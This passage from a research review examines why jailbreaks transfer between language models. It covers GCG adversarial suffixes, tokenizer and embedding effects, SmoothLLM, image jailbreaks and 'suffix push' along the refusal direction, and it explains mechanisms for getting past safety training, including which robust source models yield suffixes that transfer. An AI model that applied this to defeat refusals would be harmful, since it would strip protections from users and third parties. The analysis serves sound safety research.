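Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit the failure of safety training to generalize, but also reflect a deeper flaw in how models represent prompts. In 2026 they published a revised version of the paper as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, whose abstract contrasts shared representations with "incidental flaws" in safety training. The revision is also more careful about causation. The 2025 paper said that induced similarity "causally improves" transfer, while the 2026 abstract says that raising similarity through distillation "systematically increases" it.

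The revised version also reports that persona jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers, and suggests that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of individual models. This would help explain persuasion attacks, which mismatched generalization does not explain well. The argument is weaker for ciphers, because a second model may be unable to decode the request, however similarly the two models represent ordinary prose.

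Poor generalization and shared representations are probably parts of the same explanation. Safety training affects how a model responds to a new prompt only through the model's representation of that prompt. If a disguised request produces activations close to those of requests the model has learned to refuse, the model will probably refuse it too, but it is more likely to answer if the activations are closer to those of a harmless story. Two models that both represent the disguised request like a harmless story would then share a weakness, even if different companies had written their safety examples. On this account, safety training fails to generalize in both models, and their similar representations explain why it fails on the same prompts.

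The results of Chang and colleagues fit this combined account better than either half alone. Separate pretraining runs changed which prompts worked even when the safety data were identical, so what a model learns before safety training matters. But changing the safety data made a larger difference, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that transfer depends little on the details of safety training.

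Under the combined account, a jailbreak should work on two models if its activations lie among those of harmless prompts in both. If its activations lie near those of refused requests in only one model, it should fail mainly on that model. Testing this requires comparing where each jailbreak's activations lie in the two models, because a single similarity score for the pair doesn't distinguish one jailbreak from another. If these local comparisons predicted transfer no better than the overall score, something other than gaps in safety training would have to explain why jailbreaks transfer between similar models.

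## Why optimized suffixes often fail on other models, and when they transfer

The explanations so far don't easily account for adversarial suffixes. Two models may respond alike to a persuasive pretext because it means much the same thing to any model that can read English, but a gibberish suffix has no such shared meaning. Tests have found that these suffixes often fail on other models, even close relatives of the source model. Many researchers had come to believe that they would work almost anywhere after the 2023 paper that introduced GCG, by Zou and colleagues, reported that strings found on open models such as Vicuna also worked on commercial systems.

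A suffix search is an optimization against one model's output probabilities. For a request x and a candidate string s, it tries to raise

score(s) = log p(agreeable opening | x followed by s)

where p is the probability that the source model gives to an agreeable opening. No other model's probabilities enter the score, so nothing in the search favors a string that would also work elsewhere. Some searches add up the scores of several source models. That favors strings that work on all of them, but guarantees nothing about the next model.

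### Tokenizers, embeddings and overfitting

A suffix can fail on a new model because the target's tokenizer splits it differently. The search chose particular tokens in a particular order, but the attacker sends text, and a target that splits the text in other places receives a different sequence of tokens. With an ordinary word, this hardly matters. One tokenizer might split "raincoats" into "rain" and "coats", and another into "ra", "inco" and "ats" (both splits are invented), but each model learned what the word means from many training examples split its own way. Models have had no such training on the gibberish in a suffix.

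Even when both tokenizers split the string identically, the two models embed the tokens differently. Two tokens that are close in one model may be far apart in the other, so a token that helped on the source may do nothing on the target. These differences are harmless by themselves, as they were for the rotated models discussed earlier, and cause a failure only when the later layers do not compensate for them.

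Another possible explanation is that the search overfitted the suffix to the source model. The search tries a huge number of candidates and keeps the one that scores best, so the winning suffix's score may depend on chance features of the source model's weights, in any layer, that no other model shares.

If differences between tokenizers cause the failures, suffixes should transfer well between models that share a tokenizer. If the cause is overfitting to the source model, transfer can fail even when the two models have the same tokenizer and nearly the same weights. The target may also resist all suffixes, including those optimized against it.

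### What small edits do

Suffixes are fragile even on their source model. The often repeated finding that small edits disable them comes from *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023). They randomly changed 5% to 20% of the characters in GCG suffixes for Vicuna and Llama 2, by inserting new characters, replacing scattered ones or replacing an unbroken stretch. The attack success rate (ASR) fell by at least half at nearly every level. It fell below 1% when 10% of the characters were changed, but the paper is inconsistent about which edits did this. According to the text, it was insertions and replaced stretches, while according to a figure caption, it was scattered replacements.

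Changing 10% of a suffix's characters can alter a much larger share of its tokens. If a suffix has 20 tokens of four characters each, replacing eight of its 80 characters at random alters about seven tokens, not counting any neighbors that the tokenizer now groups differently. An unbroken stretch of eight characters overlaps only two or three tokens. If changing that stretch is also enough to disable the suffix, as the paper says, then the attack can fail even when most of its tokens are intact.

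The model is the same before and after the edit, so differences between models cannot be the cause. But if disturbing a few tokens disables a suffix on the source model, a target tokenizer that regroups a few tokens could plausibly disable it too. The experiment supports this only by analogy, because an edit changes the characters, whereas a new tokenizer changes only how they are grouped.

Robey and colleagues based a defense on this fragility. It sends several randomly altered copies of each prompt to the model and follows the majority result. The defense does not extend to readable jailbreaks. When Pratap and colleagues audited defenses on six open-weight models, character-level noise raised the attack success rate of semantic attacks in one of their case studies. A model that can handle misspelled questions can also handle a pretext with typing errors.

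### Suffix transfer among 13 open models

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested the belief that suffixes transfer everywhere. The results here come from the paper's first version (April 2024), which they later revised. They reran the GCG search on three sets of Vicuna and Guanaco models that Zou and colleagues had used as source models, and made three suffixes for each set. They then tried the suffixes on 13 open models. For each model, they measured how much a suffix raised the ASR on 25 requests compared with the same requests without it, counting any decrease as zero.

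Transfer was inconsistent. Suffixes from two of the three sets had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and those made only on Vicuna had some effect on Guanaco 7B, but transfer to OpenChat 3.5 failed. Transfer was weakest to the six models whose safety training had included preference optimization, which were from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. On Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B, the average increase in ASR was zero. Decreases also counted as zero, so none of the suffixes in that average raised the ASR.

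Meade and colleagues also optimized suffixes on the preference-trained models themselves, and these did not transfer consistently either. Suffixes optimized on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa. Both models come from the same company and use the same tokenizer, so differences in how they split text into tokens cannot explain the failure.

These targets resisted even direct attack. After up to 24 hours of searching on Llama 2 13B, the three suffixes found raised its ASR by an average of only 4 percentage points. Two of them got no harmful answers, so the whole increase must have come from the third, which succeeded on about three of the 25 requests. There is little reason to expect a suffix made on the smaller model to do much against such a resistant target. In the other direction, two of the three suffixes from the 13B model had no success to transfer. The Llama 2 result rules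 out the tokenizer as the cause in this case, but the models' general resistance explains the result at least as well as overfitting does.

A better test needs a target that suffixes can break. *Snare* (2026) comes closer. It used three families of base models, along with adapted versions to which the researchers had added a small set of trained parameters. Suffixes optimized on the base models worked well on those models but almost never on the adapted versions. Suffixes optimized on the adapted versions also almost never worked on the base models, even though the two presumably shared a tokenizer and most of their weights. However, the researchers had trained the added parameters to trap suffix searches, so the suffixes found on the adapted versions may have been poor attacks to begin with. Ordinary fine-tuning may have a smaller effect on transfer.

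The original reports of transfer may still be right. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo, though they saw little on GPT-4. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, which may partly explain the transfer, since some evidence suggests that distillation leaves models vulnerable to the same suffixes.

### Models that refuse but do not resist

Some of the models in the study had learned to refuse without preference optimization. Meade and colleagues made one of them, DistilLlama2, by training the pretrained Llama 2 7B to imitate the answers of Meta's finished chat model. The table gives the rate of harmful answers to plain requests, averaged over five safety tests.

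| Model (all 7B) | How it learned to refuse | Harmful answers, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | Meta's safety training, with preference optimization | 0.0% |
| DistilLlama2 | Imitating Llama 2 Chat | 0.2% |
| Starling-beta | Preference optimization | 1.0% |
| Saferpaca | Instruction data with a few hundred safety examples | 2.1% |
| SelfAlign | Examples that a base model wrote from human guidelines | 4.8% |
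| Vicuna | Imitating ChatGPT | 12.0% |
| Koala | Imitating larger chat models | 20.4% |

On plain requests, DistilLlama2 was almost indistinguishable from the model it had copied. Under a direct suffix search it was much weaker. Its ASR rose sharply within the first few steps, as did those of Saferpaca, SelfAlign and Vicuna, whereas the two preference-trained models gave way slowly and less often. Suffixes from other models also transferred more to the models without preference optimization, especially Koala and Saferpaca. (For each target, Meade and colleagues plotted the best of 21 sets of source models, so typical transfer was lower.)

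This comparison is useful because DistilLlama2 and Llama 2 Chat started from the same pretrained weights. A model can evidently learn from another model's answers when to refuse, without learning to keep refusing when someone adds a suffix. It is less clear whether preference optimization itself provides the resistance, because Llama 2 Chat had probably also seen far more safety data, and the experiment did not vary the method and the amount of data separately.

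Suffixes would therefore look fairly transferable if tested only on Koala and useless if tested only on Llama 2 Chat, regardless of the tokenizers.

### Optimized images

Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text, so an attacker can optimize an image, which never passes through a text tokenizer. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, optimized images to make such models answer harmful requests and tested whether the images transferred among more than 40 open models. Each image worked on the model it was optimized against but had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same language model or vision component. An image optimized against eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on models outside the group.

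The attacks transferred only between nearly identical models. In one test, the target started from the same weights as the source and trained on the same data plus some more. Its score for harmful and helpful answers, as judged by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the source. In another, the researchers attacked a model after one pass through its training data and tried the image on the same model after three passes. The score there was about 40%, not far above the score of about 30% without an attack. Changing the training from one stage to two eliminated transfer, even though the starting weights were the same. The image worked nearly as well on the target as on its sources only when the researchers attacked eight models closely related to the target together.

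Tokenizer mismatch is therefore not necessary for brittleness. An optimized input can fail on another model without any text being split differently.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the image search may have had too much freedom. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10^104 possible versions, while a color image of 512 by 512 pixels has about 10^1,900,000. With so many to choose from, a search can presumably find an image that suits one model and no other, and attacking eight models adds few constraints. Breaking eight models took about as many steps as breaking one, which fits this idea. By the same reasoning, a suffix search should also overfit, but less.

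Suffixes may also overfit to the request they were made for, though the evidence is weak. *AnchorRep* (2026) compared 15 suffixes from five source models and found that those with a poor score on the search's objective worked on other requests 71.3% of the time, against 46.3% for those with a good score. The paper's hypothesis is that long optimization ties a suffix to the tokens of the original request. But success also depended strongly on the model, and 15 selected suffixes are too few to separate the effect of the score from that of the model. Meade and colleagues found no such problem in models without preference optimization, where suffixes made on 25 requests worked even better on 25 new ones. Neither result measures overfitting to a model, because a suffix may work on every request to one model and on none to another.

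### Evidence for tokenizer and embedding effects

Differences between tokenizers could still cause many of the failures, even if they aren't the only cause. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) measured how much the vocabularies of different models overlap. Each row of the table gives the share of one model's tokens that also exist in the other models' vocabularies.

| Tokens of | In Llama 2 | In Qwen | In GPT-3.5/4 | In Gemini Pro | In Llama 3 |
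|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (32,000 tokens) | – | 60% | 54% | 85% | 60% |
| Qwen (151,643 tokens) | 11% | – | 66% | 65% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5/4 (100,263 tokens) | 14% | 99% | – | 68% | 100% |

A model can share more tokens with another company's model than with its own predecessor. Llama 3's vocabulary contains every token in OpenAI's vocabulary but only 60% of the tokens in Llama 2's. If tokenizer overlap determined how well suffixes transfer, suffixes optimized on Llama 3 might transfer better to GPT-4 than to Llama 2.

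The same paper compared how different tokenizers split finished suffixes. Suffixes optimized on several models at once were split more similarly across tokenizers than suffixes optimized on a single model. We would expect this if splitting a suffix differently ruins it, because a suffix optimized on several models has to work under all of their tokenizers. However, it also has to work through all of the models' layers, so it is less likely to depend on the quirks of one model. Because optimizing on several models both makes the splits more similar and reduces overfitting, the comparison does not show which of these helps transfer.

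Some strings transfer between models with considerably different tokenizers, so a mismatch at most makes transfer harder. GPT-3.5's vocabulary contains barely half of Llama 2's tokens, yet suffixes from Vicuna, which inherited Llama's tokenizer, worked on it. Transfer also happens outside jailbreaking. In *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, Si, Li and colleagues (2025) found that ten-token strings made on small Llama and Qwen models lengthened the reasoning of OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini.

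Researchers could isolate the effect of tokenization with a single model. Most strings can be split into tokens in several valid ways, so they could feed the model the same suffix under each split. The characters, embeddings and weights would stay the same, so any fall in attack success rate would be due to the split.

In the best test of embeddings, Gupta and colleagues fed 80 learned vectors at a time directly into language models instead of using tokens. The vectors mostly failed on separately developed models, but they transferred among 13 versions of one small Llama 3 model, taken before and after various amounts of fine-tuning. The activations of any two of those versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for separately developed models.

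But a suffix is text, so the target model looks up its own embedding for each token, and its layers were trained with those embeddings. The vectors' failure to transfer therefore doesn't show that suffixes fail for the same reason. If anything, this difference helps explain why suffixes sometimes transfer.

The same distinction matters for the image results, because in the models that Schaeffer and colleagues attacked, a projector converts the picture into vectors for the language model. An image therefore arrives more like the 80 vectors than like text. Gupta and colleagues found that different models' projectors produced dissimilar vectors for the same image. When they attacked the projector's output and considered only the language model, the attacks did transfer. They also made text suffixes on pairs of models from the same collection and tried them on 14 others. A single suffix's ASR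 ranged from 0% to 100% across these targets, and there was some sign that suffixes transferred better when the language model was from the same family.

So the images may have failed because of a mismatch in internal representations, which is closer to the embedding explanation than to overfitting. They still show that transfer can fail without a tokenizer mismatch. They are weaker evidence that text suffixes fail because of overfitting, since some suffixes worked on the same kind of model. However, building a vision-language model often damages the safety training of its language model, so some of those 14 targets may have been easy to attack.

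### Suffix push

The most detailed study of successful suffixes looks at how they move a model's activations along its refusal direction. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, whose 2026 revision is the source of the figures here, made 10,000 suffixes on each of four models: Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. Each set had 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests. They then measured how far each suffix moved the activation at the end of the request. Their main measure, suffix push, is the drop in the activation's score along the refusal direction r:

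push = (activation without suffix · r) − (activation with suffix · r)

The dot stands for multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. The invented model A from the discussion of refusal directions had r = (3, 1) and refused any prompt with a score above 12. One of its harmful requests had the activation (5, 1), and two invented suffixes might move it like this:

| Input (invented) | Activation | Score along r | Push | Sideways shift | Outcome |
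|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | (5, 1) | 16 | – | – | Refuses |
| With suffix 1 | (2, 3) | 9 | 7 | 2.8 | Complies |
| With suffix 2 | (3, 6) | 15 | 1 | 5.4 | Refuses |

The sideways shift is the distance moved at right angles to r. Suffix 2 moves the activation further overall, but mostly in directions that do not affect this model's refusal. Whether a suffix works also depends on the request's starting score. The other two harmful requests in that example scored 15 and 20. A push of 7 would lower them to 8 and 13, so the model would answer the first and still refuse the second.

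Push was closely related to success in all four models. When push was the only predictor, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and by 13 to 35 on the others. A larger sideways shift was also associated with more success, but after controlling for push, the shift's effect was small and differed in sign between models. The starting score mattered most on Vicuna, where requests also varied most along the refusal direction.

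The similarity of two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix made for one would work on the other. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity multiplied the odds of success by at most 1.9, and similarity accounted for less than 5% of the variation in success in every model. A suffix with a large push seems to weaken refusal in general, not just on one topic.

These results need some care because almost all of them concern suffixes that move between requests on a single model. Ball and colleagues also measured push just before the model answers, when a low score along the refusal direction may be little more than an early sign that the model is about to comply. That could explain why push and success go together. An intervention gives some reason to think that push is a cause. When the researchers favored suffixes with a larger push, success on Llama 3.2 rose modestly, from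 1.4% to 2.1% of attempts at the best setting, but it fell below 1.4% when they favored push too heavily.

The transfer test covered one pair of models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes optimized on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than the reverse. For transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, push again predicted which attacks worked, and an increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8. So few attacks transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2 that no feature had a statistically significant effect.

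The models' general resistance to attack explains this asymmetry better than a tokenizer mismatch does, because the same two tokenizers are involved in both directions. Llama 3.2 was the hardest of the four models to break with suffixes carried over from other requests, and Qwen was the easiest. Other kinds of attack also transfer more readily from robust models to weak ones.

### How gibberish can act on a shared mechanism

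A suffix can lower a refusal score without meaning anything. Each layer of a model combines information from all the earlier tokens, and by the end of the prompt the result has some component along the refusal direction. The request raises that component, and the model complies if the fragments in the suffix lower it far enough. Gupta and colleagues noticed that some of their successful suffixes produced harmful answers that looked nothing like the responses the search had aimed for. They take this as a sign that the string overrides the model's instructions in general, rather than only forcing an agreeable first word.

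An optimized suffix works on a second model only if that model has its own refusal mechanism and its layers turn the suffix's fragments into something that counts against refusal. Many chat models meet the first condition. Whether a model meets the second depends on its tokenizer, its embeddings and the accidents of its training, each of which can change how the fragments affect the refusal decision. This would explain why the same suffix can succeed on one model and fail completely on a closely related one.

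It would also explain why some suffixes transfer better than others. In invented model A, the request with a score of 16 needs a push of at least 4. Suppose a second model has the same scores and threshold, but every suffix keeps only 60% of its push there. A suffix with a push of 7 on model A would keep 4.2 and succeed, while one with a push of 5 would keep 3 and fail, although both worked on model A. Real models do not share a scale, and the loss surely varies from string to string, but a suffix that only just works on its source model will fail if it loses any of its push.

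A search on a robust source must find a larger push to succeed, so its successful suffixes should have more margin on a weaker target. The results for Llama 3.2 and Qwen fit this explanation. So does a result in *Snare*, where suffixes from Llama 3 8B transferred better to models with other architectures than suffixes from two other open models did. But neither study measured the push of the same suffix on both its source and its target, which is the most important missing evidence for this explanation. If push on the source hardly predicted push on the target, the margin would be irrelevant, and the asymmetry would have to come from the weakness of the targets alone.
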